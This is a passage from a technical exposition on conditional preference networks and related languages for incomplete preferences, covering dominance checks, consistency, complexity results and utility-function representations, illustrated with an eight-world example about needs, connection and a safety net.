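01010 → 01110 → 01100 → 01101 → 00101 → 00001 → 00011 → 10011 → 11011 → 11111.

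The two worlds differ in only three features. The other two features flip away from their final values and back, because their children can improve only under the temporary values. Comparing two worlds feature by feature can therefore miss that one dominates the other.

Finding the best world is much easier. If the graph has no cycles, we can go through the features, parents before children, and set each to its best value given the values already chosen. This "forward sweep" takes time proportional to the number of features. The sweep can start from any world, and each step either leaves the world unchanged or makes an improving flip. It always ends at the same world, so that world dominates all the others.

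The sweep also works when the values of some features are already fixed. Boutilier and colleagues describe a viewer for medical records in which a physician's net covers six components, including a CT image, X-rays and notes. At first the viewer hides the CT image and displays a processed version of the newer X-ray. If the user opens the top right quarter of the CT image, the software fixes that choice and sweeps again. It then displays the unprocessed X-ray and replaces the full notes with a summary.

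A shop that wants to list products in a plausible order only needs one that doesn't contradict the customer's tables, so it doesn't need dominance either. In an acyclic net with complete tables, the shop can sort m products with n features this way in time proportional to n·m². The list will usually contain comparisons that the customer never made.

### The eight worlds as a net

In the eight-world example, N is the parent of both S and G. The two original statements fill one row in each child's table. The third statement, "needs met is better", fills the table for N.

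| Feature | Condition | Order |
|---|---|---|
| N | none | met over unmet |
| S | needs met | more connection over less |
| S | needs unmet | blank |
| G | needs met | blank |
| G | needs unmet | good net over none |

The filled rows give the same eight direct comparisons as in the least-squares example, and chains of flips add five more.

| World | Dominates by one flip | Dominates by a longer chain |
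|---|---|---|
| 111 | 101, 011 | 001, 010, 000 |
| 110 | 100, 010 | 000 |
| 101 | 001 | 000 |
| 100 | 000 | none |
| 011 | 010 | none |
| 001 | 000 | none |
| 010 | none | none |
| 000 | none | none |

The longest chain, from best to worst, is 111 ≻ 101 ≻ 001 ≻ 000. The net orders 13 of the 28 pairs and leaves open the other 15, which Armstrong's least-squares function filled in. The number of complete rankings without ties that agree with the statements falls from 2,520 to 166.

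The original definition requires complete tables. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) calls a net that may have blank rows a "generalised CP-net". Such a net is a list of rules of the form "if p, then x is better than not-x", where p is any condition that doesn't mention x. The net is locally complete if, in every situation, at least one rule applies for each feature. It is locally consistent if no situation triggers two opposite rules for the same feature. The eight-world net is locally consistent but not locally complete.

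If a row is blank, the sweep has to branch. It sets N = 1 and S = 1, then finds no preference about the safety net. Both 111 and 110 are therefore undominated, and the speaker would have to fill in the row to decide between them.

How the speaker fills in the two blanks has a large effect on the number of ranked pairs.

| Connection when needs are unmet | Safety net when needs are met | Pairs ranked |
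|---|---|---|
| blank | blank | 13 |
| more is better | more is better | 19 |
| more is better | less is better | 22 |
| less is better | less is better | 26 |

The third line describes someone who considers a safety net a waste of money once needs are met. This person prefers 110 to 111 because it avoids the waste, and 111 to 011 because it meets the needs, so they prefer 110 to 011. If they always preferred having a net, 110 and 011 would be unranked. When a child's preference reverses with the parent's value, chains of preferences that pass through the reversal make the parent outweigh the child. The soup and wine tables ranked all four dinners for the same reason. People filling in a table usually think about one feature at a time, and may be surprised by what the rows imply about the importance of the others.

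### Blank rows and ties

A row of a CP-net can either mark two values as equally good or leave them unranked. One may flip between equally good values in either direction, but not between unranked ones. Boutilier and colleagues show that ties can produce a contradiction even in a graph without cycles.

Suppose a traveller doesn't mind whether they go to the coast or the mountains, but wants to pack a swimsuit for the coast and boots for the mountains. If "doesn't mind" means a tie, then with all else equal we get

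coast with swimsuit ≻ coast with boots ~ mountains with boots ≻ mountains with swimsuit ~ coast with swimsuit.

The tie between destinations implies that the coast with a swimsuit is better than itself, which is a contradiction. The traveller's attitude is reasonable, but a tie would mean that they don't mind where they go even when the contents of the suitcase stay the same. Leaving the destination's preference row blank avoids the contradiction. A tie is safe if the preferences over the child variables are the same for both tied values.

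*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), a later paper that extends CP-nets to describe moral judgements, treats indifference about a feature as missing preference information. This is convenient if the net only has to predict what people choose, but a blank row in the preference table could then mean either that someone finds two values equally good or that they have no view.

### Cycles in the graph, and cycles among worlds

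If the graph has no directed cycles and every row is strict, the statements can't contradict one another. To prove this, we construct a ranking that satisfies all of them. We pick a feature with no parents and put all the worlds with its best value at the top, then those with its second-best value, and so on. Within each group, we do the same with the remaining features. In the eight-world example, this puts all four worlds with needs met above the other four. The same guarantee holds for locally consistent nets with incomplete tables, because we can fill any blank rows arbitrarily first. The ranking also contains many preferences that the speaker didn't state, such as 100 over 011.

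With a cycle in the graph, the tables matter. Consider someone who is redecorating and can choose light or dark for both the walls and the curtains. When they think about curtains, they want them to match the walls. When they think about walls, they want them to contrast with the curtains. Each feature is the other's parent. Starting with both light, improving flips lead round in a circle:

1. The curtains are light, so dark walls are better.
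2. The walls are dark, so dark curtains are better.
3. The curtains are dark, so light walls are better.
4. The walls are light, so light curtains are better, and the room is back where it started.

Every row is a valid order, so the net is locally consistent, yet each of the four worlds dominates itself. Goldsmith and colleagues use a net of this form to show that checking each table separately isn't enough to establish that the whole net is consistent.

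Their example of a harmless cycle is a diner choosing wine and a main course. The diner prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and prefers red wine if the main course is meat and white wine if it is fish. The graph is again a two-way cycle, but the preferences between worlds don't form a cycle. Red wine with meat is preferred to both mixed dinners, and so is white wine with fish. The net doesn't rank the two matched dinners against each other, or the two mixed ones, so it orders four of the six pairs.

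If two yes/no features each depend on the other, there are four ways to fill in their preference tables. The statements are consistent if both tables favor matching values or both favor differing values, and contradictory in the other two cases.

Boutilier and colleagues limited most of their results to acyclic nets. They had found it hard to invent natural cyclic ones, since a cycle implies that all its features are equally important. The wine example seems to be a natural one, as many people choose food and wine together without treating either as more important. Boutilier and colleagues also suggested merging the features in a cycle into one. This is easy for the diner, who would choose among four complete dinners, but merging ten yes/no features creates one feature with 1,024 values.

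### How hard it is to check

In a small net, one can draw an arrow for every improving flip and search the arrows, as with Armstrong's maps. A complete net with n yes/no features has n·2^(n−1) arrows. With twenty features there are about ten million, which a laptop can search. Sixty features give far too many, which raises the question of whether a cleverer method can work directly from the tables.

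Goldsmith and colleagues prove that deciding whether one world dominates another is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether a net is consistent. There is therefore probably no efficient algorithm for either problem in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

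The proof uses planning problems in a language called STRIPS. Such a problem has a list of yes/no facts, a starting state, a goal state and a set of actions. Each action has conditions under which it works, and a list of facts that it changes. Deciding whether any sequence of actions leads to the goal is known to be PSPACE-complete. Boutilier and colleagues had already noticed that looking for dominance is a form of planning, in which the worse world is the start, the better world is the goal and every improving flip is an action. That shows dominance is no harder than planning. To show that it is equally hard, one has to translate any planning problem into preferences, which takes four steps:

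1. Add a counter that goes up with every action and eventually stops. No state can then repeat, so the preferences will be consistent. The counter runs long enough for the shortest plan, which never visits a state twice.
2. Split each action into smaller ones that change a single fact, because a flip changes only one feature. An extra fact records which action is in progress, so that another can't begin halfway through.
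3. Turn each small action into a rule. An action that makes x true under condition p becomes "if p, then x is better than not-x". A plan is now exactly a sequence of improving flips.
4. Fill in the blank rows. Each feature gets a twin and always prefers to equal it. The twin follows the original rules when all the other features match their twins, and otherwise prefers to equal its own feature. Each original flip becomes two, first of the twin and then of the feature.

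Because of the fourth step, the hardness result also holds for nets with complete tables. Dominance remains PSPACE-complete even when the net is guaranteed to be consistent. The proof for consistency takes a planning problem in which no state can repeat and adds an action that leads from the goal back to the start. The actions can then run in a loop exactly when the original problem has a plan.

Many useful cases are easier, particularly when all the features are yes/no and none has many parents.

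| Question | Kind of net | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Are the statements consistent? | Acyclic, strict rows | Always yes |
| Are the statements consistent? | Any | PSPACE-complete |
| Which world is best? | Acyclic, complete tables | One sweep |
| Does one world dominate another? | Each feature has at most one parent, no cycles | Quadratic in the number of features |
| Does one world dominate another? | No cycles even if one ignores the arrows' directions | Polynomial |
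| Does one world dominate another? | At most one directed path between any two features | NP-complete |
| Does one world dominate another? | Any | PSPACE-complete |

The eight-world net belongs to the quadratic case because S and G have one parent each. The method still works with blank rows. The problem can be harder when features have more than two values. Boutilier and colleagues prove that if some rows are only partly filled in, finding a sequence of flips is no longer in NP, even when the features have three values and form a single chain. They leave open the exact difficulty for acyclic yes/no nets.

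These are worst-case results, and the nets in the proofs don't resemble a person's preferences about dinner. Quick tests can also settle many queries without a search. For example, if the supposedly better world has a worse value of a feature with no parents, it can't dominate. But the results mean we can't promise a quick answer for every net a person might write down.

### What a net cannot express

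Forbidding cycles rules out most complete rankings when there are more than two features. With two yes/no features, there are 24 rankings of the four worlds without ties, and 16 of them agree with some acyclic net. The other eight put two worlds that differ in both features in the top two places, as the wine drinker does. With three features, there are 488 acyclic nets with complete tables, and together they allow 3,504 of the 40,320 rankings, or just under 9%. Goldsmith and colleagues cite a 2008 result of Xia, Conitzer and Lang that the rankings compatible with acyclic nets become exponentially rarer as yes/no features are added. If cycles are allowed, every ranking agrees with some net, because the tables can list the better value of each feature for every combination of the others, but such tables are very large.

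A CP-net can be consistent with a ranking without expressing it. Suppose the speaker values both connection and a safety net when needs are met, but cares more about connection, and so prefers 110 to 101. They can't write this preference as a row, because a row compares worlds that differ in one feature and these differ in two. It can't follow from other rows either, because a sequence of improving flips from 101 to 110 would have to remove the safety net, and no improving flip does that if the speaker always prefers to have one. The same applies to any two features whose preferences are unconditional.

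The soup and wine example ranks pairs that differ in both features only because the wine preference reverses. The resulting priority always favours the parent, and the person can't choose its direction or strength separately from the tables. To say "connection matters more than a safety net", they need a different kind of statement that lets other features vary.

### Armstrong's maps as tables

In Armstrong's September definition, a one-to-one map l takes each world x to a worse one, l(x). If l changes only one yes/no feature, X, it translates exactly into a conditional preference network. Let P be the set of backgrounds in which l changes X from 1 to 0, and Q the set in which it changes X from 0 to 1. The corresponding rules are "if P, then X = 1 is better" and "if Q, then X = 0 is better". For backgrounds in neither set, the preference over X is left blank.

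For the statement about connection, P contains the two backgrounds with N = 1 and Q is empty, so the rule is "if needs are met, more connection is better". The translation also works in reverse. The whole table for a yes/no feature is a single map, provided that no row contains both orders. A row with both orders would create a closed loop of two worlds in the map.

A net therefore needs at most one map for each feature. In the example of the walls and curtains, two maps that have no loops on their own form a loop together. The search for such loops grows with the number of worlds, and the PSPACE result suggests that no method avoids this kind of growth in every case.

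Armstrong's maps can change many features at once, as when he replaces an ice-cream with a kick in the groin. A CP-net can express that comparison only if both are values of the same feature. A CP-net also includes every combination of feature values as a world, whereas Armstrong wanted to exclude combinations such as a village of 10^20 people. The preferences in Armstrong's scheme also have weights, which a CP-net cannot record.

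In exchange, the net again records what stays the same, which he dropped between March and September. The two worlds being compared must match on everything except the feature in question, and that feature's parents are the matching features that affect the preference. The table is better for recording what someone said they preferred all else being equal, while the map is better for comparisons that didn't hold all else equal.

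### Comparing a person's net with an ethical one

Two CP-nets over the same features can represent two people, or one person's wishes and a set of rules. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes a method that uses one CP-net for a person's preferences and another for ethical priorities. If the distance between the two is below a threshold, the system follows the preferences. Otherwise, it goes down the person's ordering until it finds a decision within a second threshold of the ethical one.

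*On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) defines the distance by extending Kendall tau, which counts the pairs that two rankings order in opposite ways, to the partial orders that the nets produce. An exact count requires checking every pair of worlds, so the paper also defines two approximations that can be computed in time polynomial in the number of features. *CPMetric* (2018) trains a neural network to estimate the distance instead. It stresses that the distance should depend on the orders and not on how many table entries differ, since one entry can affect few pairs or many.

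The distance between two nets also depends on how we count pairs that only one of them ranks. The person who considers a safety net a waste of money when needs are met has a preference net that ranks 22 of the 28 pairs. If all three features are unconditionally good in the ethical net, it ranks 19. The two nets rank 16 pairs the same way and 2 in opposite ways, and only one net ranks another 5. If each of those 5 pairs counts as half a disagreement, the distance is 4.5, 2.5 of which comes from these pairs. If they count for nothing, the distance is 2. A threshold of 3 would therefore block the person's preferences under the first rule and allow them under the second.

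A count of pairs also treats every disagreement as equally serious. A preference that is harmless in most worlds and terrible in a few may reverse only a small fraction of the pairs. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia 2018) reports experiments in which following the ethical principles did not make decisions significantly worse by the person's own preferences. This suggests that the method sacrifices little of what the person wants, but it doesn't test whether the distance detects the disagreements that matter. Rossi and Mattei themselves point out that CP-nets have limited expressive power and ask whether richer logics could replace them. Many ethical principles are about trade-offs, which a CP-net can't represent.

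Sometimes we want a single net to represent the preferences of several people. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) proves that a very simple method comes within a factor of 4/3 of the best possible result for a class of nets that includes all trees.

### Filling in the tables

All of this assumes that someone has filled in the tables. The eight-world net needs only five answers, but the person must also identify the parents, and few people describe their preferences in that form. Recent work on other kinds of preference models uses language models to address a similar problem. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a language model between the bidder and a combinatorial auction, in which people bid on bundles of items. In the paper's experiments, the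 best design reached approximately efficient outcomes with a fifth as many queries as a classical method.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies the idea to university courses. A student describes their preferences in ordinary text, and a language model answers comparison questions for them. When asked directly, the model often answered inaccurately, especially if the text was long and mentioned many courses. Making it reason in structured steps improved its accuracy. In the experiments, a language model also simulated the students, using a known utility function, so every comparison had a correct answer.

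Real speakers often have no such answer. Neither system produces a CP-net, but the same approach could turn a person's description into parents and rows, which the person could then read and correct. A test would need simulated speakers with gaps in their preferences, and should count any row filled in without basis as an error. In the eight-world example, a plausible guess for the two blank rows would raise the number of ranked pairs from 13 to 19, and the finished net would not mark the six extra pairs as guesses.

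## Relaxing the demand that all else be equal

A conditional preference network can't record that connection matters more than a safety net. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2006) adds statements of importance to the network. Nic Wilson's conditional preference theories, first published in 2004, let each statement name the features that don't have to stay equal.

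### Saying which feature matters more

Importance makes no difference to someone who can always have the best option. Brafman and colleagues describe a man dressing for the evening who prefers black to white for both his jacket and his trousers. If the two match, he wants a red shirt, because a white one would look colourless. If they differ, he wants a white shirt, because a red one would be too flashy. His best outfit is therefore a black suit with a red shirt. But suppose he has only a black velvet jacket, white velvet trousers, a white silk jacket and black silk trousers, and he can't mix velvet and silk. These preferences don't determine whether he should wear the velvet suit or the silk one.

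A TCP-net (the T stands for trade-offs) can include an arrow from the jacket to the trousers, which means that the jacket is more important. In general, X is more important than Y if, whenever two worlds agree on everything except X and Y, the one with the better value of X is better, whatever the values of Y. Adding the arrow raises the number of pairs of outfits that the man's preferences rank from 24 to 27, out of 28. They still don't rank a black jacket, white trousers and a red shirt against a white jacket, black trousers and a white shirt, because the first outfit has the better jacket but the wrong shirt.

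Which of two features matters more can also depend on other features. In another of their examples, a smoker is flying to a conference. On a daytime KLM flight, he cares more about a stop in Amsterdam than about business class, but on a daytime British Airways flight, he cares more about business class. A TCP-net records this in a table for the pair of features, and some entries may be blank.

We can add the same kind of arrow to the eight worlds. If all three features are always good, the ceteris paribus statements rank 19 of the 28 pairs. If the speaker adds that needs are more important than either connection or a safety net, and that connection is more important than a safety net, the total rises to 27. The only unranked pair is 100 and 011, because each arrow compares two features while the third stays the same. Meeting someone's needs may be worth more than either connection or a safety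 net, but less than both together. Brafman and colleagues left out importance statements about more than two features because they thought people would not find them natural and that they would make the computations harder.

### Naming the features that may vary

The language that Wilson (2011) develops in *Computational techniques for a simple theory of conditional preferences* has no such limit. Its statements have the form

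given u, x is better than x′, whatever happens to the features in W.

Here u is an assignment of values to some features, x and x′ are two values of one other feature X, and W is a set of features that contains neither X nor any feature that u assigns. In *Logical Conditional Preference Theories* (2015), such a statement means that the world (t, u, x, w) is better than the world (t, u, x′, w′) for every assignment t to the features that the statement doesn't mention and all assignments w and w′ to W.

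If W is empty, the two worlds differ only in X, and the statement is part of an ordinary CP-net. If W contains all the features except X and those in u, then X alone determines the comparison. Such a statement is called lexicographic, because a dictionary likewise orders two words by their first letters alone when those letters differ. An importance arrow from X to Y is the case where W contains only Y.

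If there are n yes/no features and W contains k of them, an unconditional statement ranks 2^(n−1+k) pairs of worlds. With twenty features, that is 524,288 pairs if W is empty. If W contains every feature except the one the statement is about, it is about 275 billion, just over half of all pairs.

Van Benthem and colleagues attach to a preference a set Γ, which is the opposite of W because it lists what stays equal. Wilson later used such a list too, in statements of the form "p is better than q, with the features in T held fixed". Since p and q can each describe several features, this form also covers Armstrong's comparison of an ice-cream with a kick in the groin.

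In the eight-world example, the speaker can now say "needs met is better, whatever the connection and safety net". This ranks all 16 pairs in which needs are met in only one world. The two original statements rank 4 more and transitivity adds none, so 20 of the 28 pairs are ranked. The table shows what happens if the speaker lets less vary.

| What may vary in the statement about needs | Pairs it ranks by itself | Pairs ranked with the two original statements |
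|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 13 |
| Safety net | 8 | 16 |
| Connection | 8 | 16 |
| Either one, but not both at once | 12 | 19 |
| Both | 16 | 20 |

Eight pairs remain unranked in the last row. Four are pairs of worlds where needs are met: 111 and 110, 111 and 100, 110 and 101, and 101 and 100. The other four are pairs where needs are unmet: 011 and 001, 011 and 000, 010 and 001, and 010 and 000. So the speaker still hasn't said that 111 is better than 100. There are now 36 complete rankings without ties that agree with the statements, down from 166 when the statement about needs held everything else equal.

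### What the speaker has agreed to

The stronger statement ranks seven pairs that the ceteris paribus version left open. The most demanding is 100 over 011, where the speaker must accept that a person with basic needs met but no friends or safety net is better off than a person with friends and a safety net but unmet basic needs. Many people would accept "needs come first" as a slogan but hesitate over that pair, so it is a good one to show them before recording the statement.

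The yes/no features also make the statement look weaker than it is. If needs could be met to ten different degrees, "better-met needs are better, whatever else happens" would rank the smallest improvement in needs above any gain in connection. Brafman and colleagues raise this problem for their own definition, using the example of a traveller who may accept a slightly worse airline for a better departure time, but not the worst airline on the list. They suggest merging the two features into one and ranking the combinations, which is more precise but needs a larger table.

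If health is added to the description as a fourth feature and W still contains only connection and the safety net, the statement about needs ranks 32 of the 120 pairs of worlds, and the two worlds in each of those pairs have equal health. If the speaker meant "whatever else happens", the statement ranks 64 pairs. Listing the features explicitly in W seems the better default, because it lifts the requirement of equality only for features that the speaker has considered.

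### When importance statements conflict

Unconditional ceteris paribus statements about different features can't contradict one another, but importance statements can. For example, if worlds differ only in needs and connection, 10 is the world with needs met and little connection, and 01 is the reverse. If meeting needs is better however much connection each world has, then 10 is better than 01. If more connection is better whether or not needs are met in each world, then 01 is better than 10. Together, these statements imply that 10 is better than itself. If each preference held only with all else equal, 10 and 01 would be unranked.

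Wilson gives several conditions that guarantee consistency. The simplest uses a graph of the features. Each statement adds an arrow to X from every feature in the condition u, as in a CP-net, and an arrow from X to every feature in W. If the graph has no directed cycle and no situation triggers opposite preferences about the same feature, the statements are consistent. In the two-feature example, the arrows run both ways between needs and connection, forming a cycle. In the eight-world example, all the arrows start at needs, so the 20 rankings can't contain a contradiction.

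Wilson's weaker condition, conditional acyclicity, allows the order of importance to vary from case to case. It requires a tree in which each node has one feature and a ranking of that feature's values. To compare two worlds, we follow the tree until we reach a feature on which they differ, and the world with the better value ranks higher. Every such tree gives a complete ranking without cycles, so any set of statements that agrees with such a ranking is consistent. For the eight worlds, the tree can start with needs. If needs are met, connection comes before the safety net, and if they are unmet, the safety net comes before connection.

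Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, give an algorithm that builds the tree from the top. With one feature at each node, it works like this:

1. Look at the statements that could still apply on this branch and whose own feature has not yet come up.
2. Choose a feature that isn't in W for any of these statements about another feature, and whose values can be ranked in agreement with all of them.
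3. Make a branch for each value of that feature and repeat. If no feature qualifies, no tree agrees with the statements.

Safety net and connection can't come first in the example because both are in W for the statement about needs. The tree may have as many leaves as there are worlds. Fargier and Mengin prove that deciding whether a tree exists is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every set of statements.

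Brafman and colleagues find a similar difficulty for TCP-nets. Fixing the values of the features on which importance depends turns every conditional importance into an ordinary arrow, and they require that no choice of values produces a cycle. Checking this is coNP-hard, even if there is only one potential cycle and each importance depends on at most three yes/no features. A fast algorithm exists if each importance depends on at most two such features and there are not too many potential cycles. This is because finding values that close a cycle amounts to satisfying a logical formula, which is easy if each clause has two parts (2-SAT) but hard in general if each has three (3-SAT).

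Contradictions can also arise when no two statements conflict directly. Brafman and colleagues give an abstract example with three features, which we can turn into a choice of flat. Someone prefers a large flat to a small one and a central flat to a remote one. Size matters more to them if they work at home, and location matters more if they work in an office. They would rather work at home in a small flat, which they find cosy, and in an office if the flat is large, because it feels lonely during the day. Start with a small central flat and an office job:

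1. The flat is small, so working at home is better.
2. They work at home, so a large remote flat is better than a small central one.
3. The flat is large, so working in an office is better.
4. They work in an office, so a small central flat is better than a large remote one, and they are back where they started.

Now suppose they prefer to work at home if the flat is large and in an office if it is small. All the statements are then consistent, but their graph is the same as before, and no tree with one feature at each node agrees with them. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for consistency, and a program that relies on them will reject some reasonable people's preferences.

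### A map of the languages

Fargier and Mengin compare these schemes within a more general language, in which a statement may change several features at once and have any logical formula as its condition. They use a holiday example adapted from Wilson. A traveller can leave now or wait a month, go to one of three cities, and fly or drive. The traveller says:

- Leaving now is better, whatever the city and transport.
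- City 3 is better than city 1, and city 1 is better than city 2, all else equal.
- When leaving now, flying is better, all else equal.
- When leaving now, flying to city 1 is better than driving to city 3.
- When leaving later, driving is better, whatever the city.

These five statements rank 64 of the 66 pairs of holidays. They leave open only whether, when leaving now, flying to city 2 is better or worse than driving to city 1 or city 3. The fourth statement changes both the city and the transport, so it can't be written in Wilson's language, where each statement changes one feature and lets others vary.

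The general language can express any preorder, since in the worst case one can list the comparisons one by one, but Wilson's language can't. Suppose a diner ranks red wine with meat first, white wine with fish second, red wine with fish third and white wine with meat last. The third and fourth dinners differ in both features. To rank them in Wilson's language, the diner would have to say that one feature decides the ranking regardless of the other, which would contradict the preference for matching. Without the set W, Wilson's language can't express importance either.

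The general language can list the combinations instead of using W, but the list grows quickly. If one feature outweighs n others, a single statement becomes 3^n statements, which is 9 for the eight worlds and over a billion for twenty features. Similarly, if conditions may contain "and" but not "or", a short statement may turn into 2^n statements.

The trees can also serve as a language of their own, in which each node may contain several features and a partial order of their combinations.

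| Language | Can it express every preorder? | Are the statements consistent? | Does one world dominate another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that may change several features | Yes | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Wilson's statements | No | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Wilson's statements, if they agree with a one-feature tree | No | Always yes | At least NP-hard |
| Trees with any number of features at a node | Yes | Polynomial | Polynomial |
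| Trees with one feature at a node | No | Polynomial | Polynomial |

The PSPACE results come from Goldsmith and colleagues, whose proofs already apply to statements with an empty W. (Fargier and Mengin read each statement as "at least as good", so for them a cycle produces a tie, and the second question is whether there are any.)

Trees can be enormous, even though they look like the best choice in the table. They can express every preorder only because a tree may put all the features in one node and list the whole order there. Among the orders on the eight worlds, the one with 20 ranked pairs has a compact tree, with needs at the top and a small partial order of connection and safety net on each branch, but the one with 13 ranked pairs has no tree except the one that lists everything in a single node. Once a tree ranks two values at a node, it ranks all the worlds below them in the same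 way, regardless of the features further down. This makes comparison fast, but a person who said "all else equal" avoided that commitment.

Some tasks are easy without this commitment. In all these languages, a program can quickly check whether any world is at least as good as a given one, because it only has to look for a single statement that leads to such a world. If the statements agree with a tree that has a bounded number of features at each node, a program can also sort a list of options in polynomial time without contradicting them. Testing whether two sets of preferences give the same order is easy for CP-nets but coNP-hard for trees, even with one feature at each node, because one can write the same conditions in many ways.

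*An extended knowledge compilation map* (Fargier, Mengel and Mengin, 2024) adds operations such as fixing a feature's value or removing the feature from the description. It also includes utility functions that add up numbers for small groups of features.

### Worlds that are only partly described

All these languages assume that someone knows the value of every feature in both worlds. Huelsman (2024), in *Preference Reasoning Under Partial Alternatives*, considers a used-camera buyer with clear preferences who is reading advertisements that leave out different details. One camera possibly dominates another if it is better under at least one way of filling in the missing details, and necessarily dominates it if it is better under every way.

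If the buyer has a fixed order of importance for the features and a fixed ranking of each feature's values, both questions are easy to answer. To test for possible dominance, we fill in the first camera's missing details with the best values and the second's with the worst, then compare the two. To test for necessary dominance, we give the first camera the worst values and the second the best. This works because improving one feature can never make a camera worse. Huelsman's procedure goes through the features in order of importance and takes time proportional to their number.

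Ranked preference formulas are harder. They are a list of logical descriptions from best to worst, and a world's rank is the first description that it fits. For the eight worlds, the list might be "needs met and strong connection", then "needs met or a good net", then "anything". Comparing two fully described worlds is easy, but Huelsman proves that possible dominance is NP-complete. The proof takes any logical formula Φ, adds a new feature x, and uses this list:

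1. Φ is true and x is true.
2. x is false.
3. Anything else.

World A has x true and world B has x false, and all their other features are unknown. B always has rank 2. A has rank 1 if the values of its unknown features make Φ true, and rank 3 otherwise. So A possibly dominates B exactly when some assignment makes Φ true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem.

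Huelsman also states that necessary dominance is coNP-complete for these formulas, but the proof shows only that it is in coNP. The same construction also shows that it is coNP-hard, because A necessarily dominates B exactly when every assignment makes Φ true, and checking that is coNP-complete.

More generally, Huelsman shows that possible dominance is at least as hard as ordinary dominance, and at most one level harder in the standard hierarchy of problems above NP. For CP-nets in general, missing details don't change the difficulty class, because ordinary dominance is already PSPACE-complete and a computer can try each way of filling in the details in turn, reusing the same memory.

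Wilson's strongest statements are claims about partly described worlds. If we write 1?? for a world about which we know only that needs are met, and 0?? for one about which we know only that they are not, then "needs met is better, whatever the connection and safety net" means that 1?? necessarily dominates 0??. When the speaker holds all else equal, 1?? possibly but not necessarily dominates 0??, since 100 and 011 are unranked, and 0?? does not possibly dominate 1??. This combination could not occur under a complete ranking without ties if the two descriptions never fit the same world, because if the second can't be better, the first must be. Huelsman's results assume that the preferences are known, and leave open how hard the questions become when both the preferences and the descriptions have gaps.

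## Sets of utility functions instead of one

Economists use a set of utility functions, U, to represent a person's incomplete preferences numerically. World x is at least as good as world y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U. If every function gives the two worlds equal numbers, the person is indifferent. If one function puts x higher and another puts y higher, the worlds are incomparable. A single function cannot distinguish these two cases. The definition applies to any two worlds, however many features they differ in.

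Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes an early use of the idea. Amartya Sen accepted that nobody can compare different people's welfare precisely, but thought some rough comparisons were obvious, such as that Nero's gain from the burning of Rome didn't outweigh the losses of all the other Romans. Sen added up everyone's welfare using weights that could vary within a set.

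Suppose neither of two people's welfare may count for more than twice the other's. A policy that raises the first person's welfare by 3 units and lowers the second's by 1 is an improvement under all permitted weights, since even when the second person's welfare counts double, the total is 3 − 2 = 1. If the first person gains only 1.5, the total ranges from −0.5 to 2, so the policy is incomparable with doing nothing. A rule that accepts only changes that harm nobody would not rank either policy against doing nothing.

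### From one completion to many

Every set of utility functions produces a preorder, because ≥ is reflexive and transitive for numbers. Every preorder also comes from such a set, though this is less obvious. The proof starts with a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (Andrikopoulos, 2017) states it for partial orders, which are preorders without ties. According to the theorem, every partial order has a completion, and for any two unranked worlds x and y, we can choose which one the completion ranks higher.

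To put x above y, we also have to put every world a that is at or above x above every world b that is at or below y. This can't create a cycle, because if some b were already at or above some a, then y would already be above x by transitivity, and the two wouldn't be unranked. The enlarged relation is again a partial order, so we can pick another unranked pair and repeat. With finitely many worlds, the process ends in a complete ranking. Infinite sets need Zorn's lemma, a standard principle for arguments with infinitely many steps.

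In the eight-world order with 13 ranked pairs, 110 and 011 are not ranked against each other. Suppose we rank 011 above 110. Then every world at or above 011 (011 and 111) ranks above every world at or below 110 (110, 100, 010 and 000). Three of these eight comparisons were already in the order, so the total rises from 13 to 18.

Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller used Szpilrajn's theorem in 1941 to recover a partial order from its completions. For each unranked pair x and y, we can choose one completion that ranks x above y and another that ranks y above x. The chosen completions then all rank a pair the same way only if the original order ranks it that way. If there are finitely many worlds, we can turn each completion into a utility function by numbering its ranks, and these functions form a set U that represents the order. Andrikopoulos notes that David Donaldson and John Weymark extended the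 result to preorders with ties.

### Three rankings for the eight worlds

This construction is wasteful. The eight-world order has 15 unranked pairs, so it would produce 30 rankings. Dushnik and Miller called the smallest number that works the dimension of the order. Here it is three. One suitable choice, from best to worst, is:

1. 111, 101, 001, 110, 100, 000, 011, 010
2. 110, 100, 111, 011, 010, 101, 001, 000
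3. 111, 011, 110, 010, 100, 101, 001, 000

If the top world in each ranking gets 8 and the bottom world gets 1, these are the utilities:

| World | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 110 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 101 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 011 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 010 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 001 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 000 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A world dominates another if its number is higher in all three columns. This gives exactly the 13 pairs that the conditional preference network ranked. The first two rankings alone agree on 16 pairs. The three extra pairs are 110 above 011, 100 above 011, and 100 above 010, all of which the third ranking reverses.

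No other choice of two rankings would work. The two rankings must put every unranked pair in opposite orders. Suppose a is unranked with both b and c, and b dominates c. Then each ranking must put a either above both b and c or below both. If one ranking put b above a and a above c, the other would have to put c above a and a above b. That would put c above b, which contradicts the dominance of b over c.

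In the ranking that has 111 above 110, worlds 101 and 011 are also above 110. This is because 110 is not ranked against 111, 101 or 011, and 111 dominates 101 and 011.

- 101 is above 110, and 110 dominates 010, so 101 is above 010. Since 101 is unranked with 011 and 010, and 011 dominates 010, 101 must also be above 011.
- 011 is above 110, and 110 dominates 000, so 011 is above 000. Since 011 is unranked with 101 and 000, and 101 dominates 000, 011 must also be above 101.

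The two conclusions contradict each other, so two rankings are not enough.

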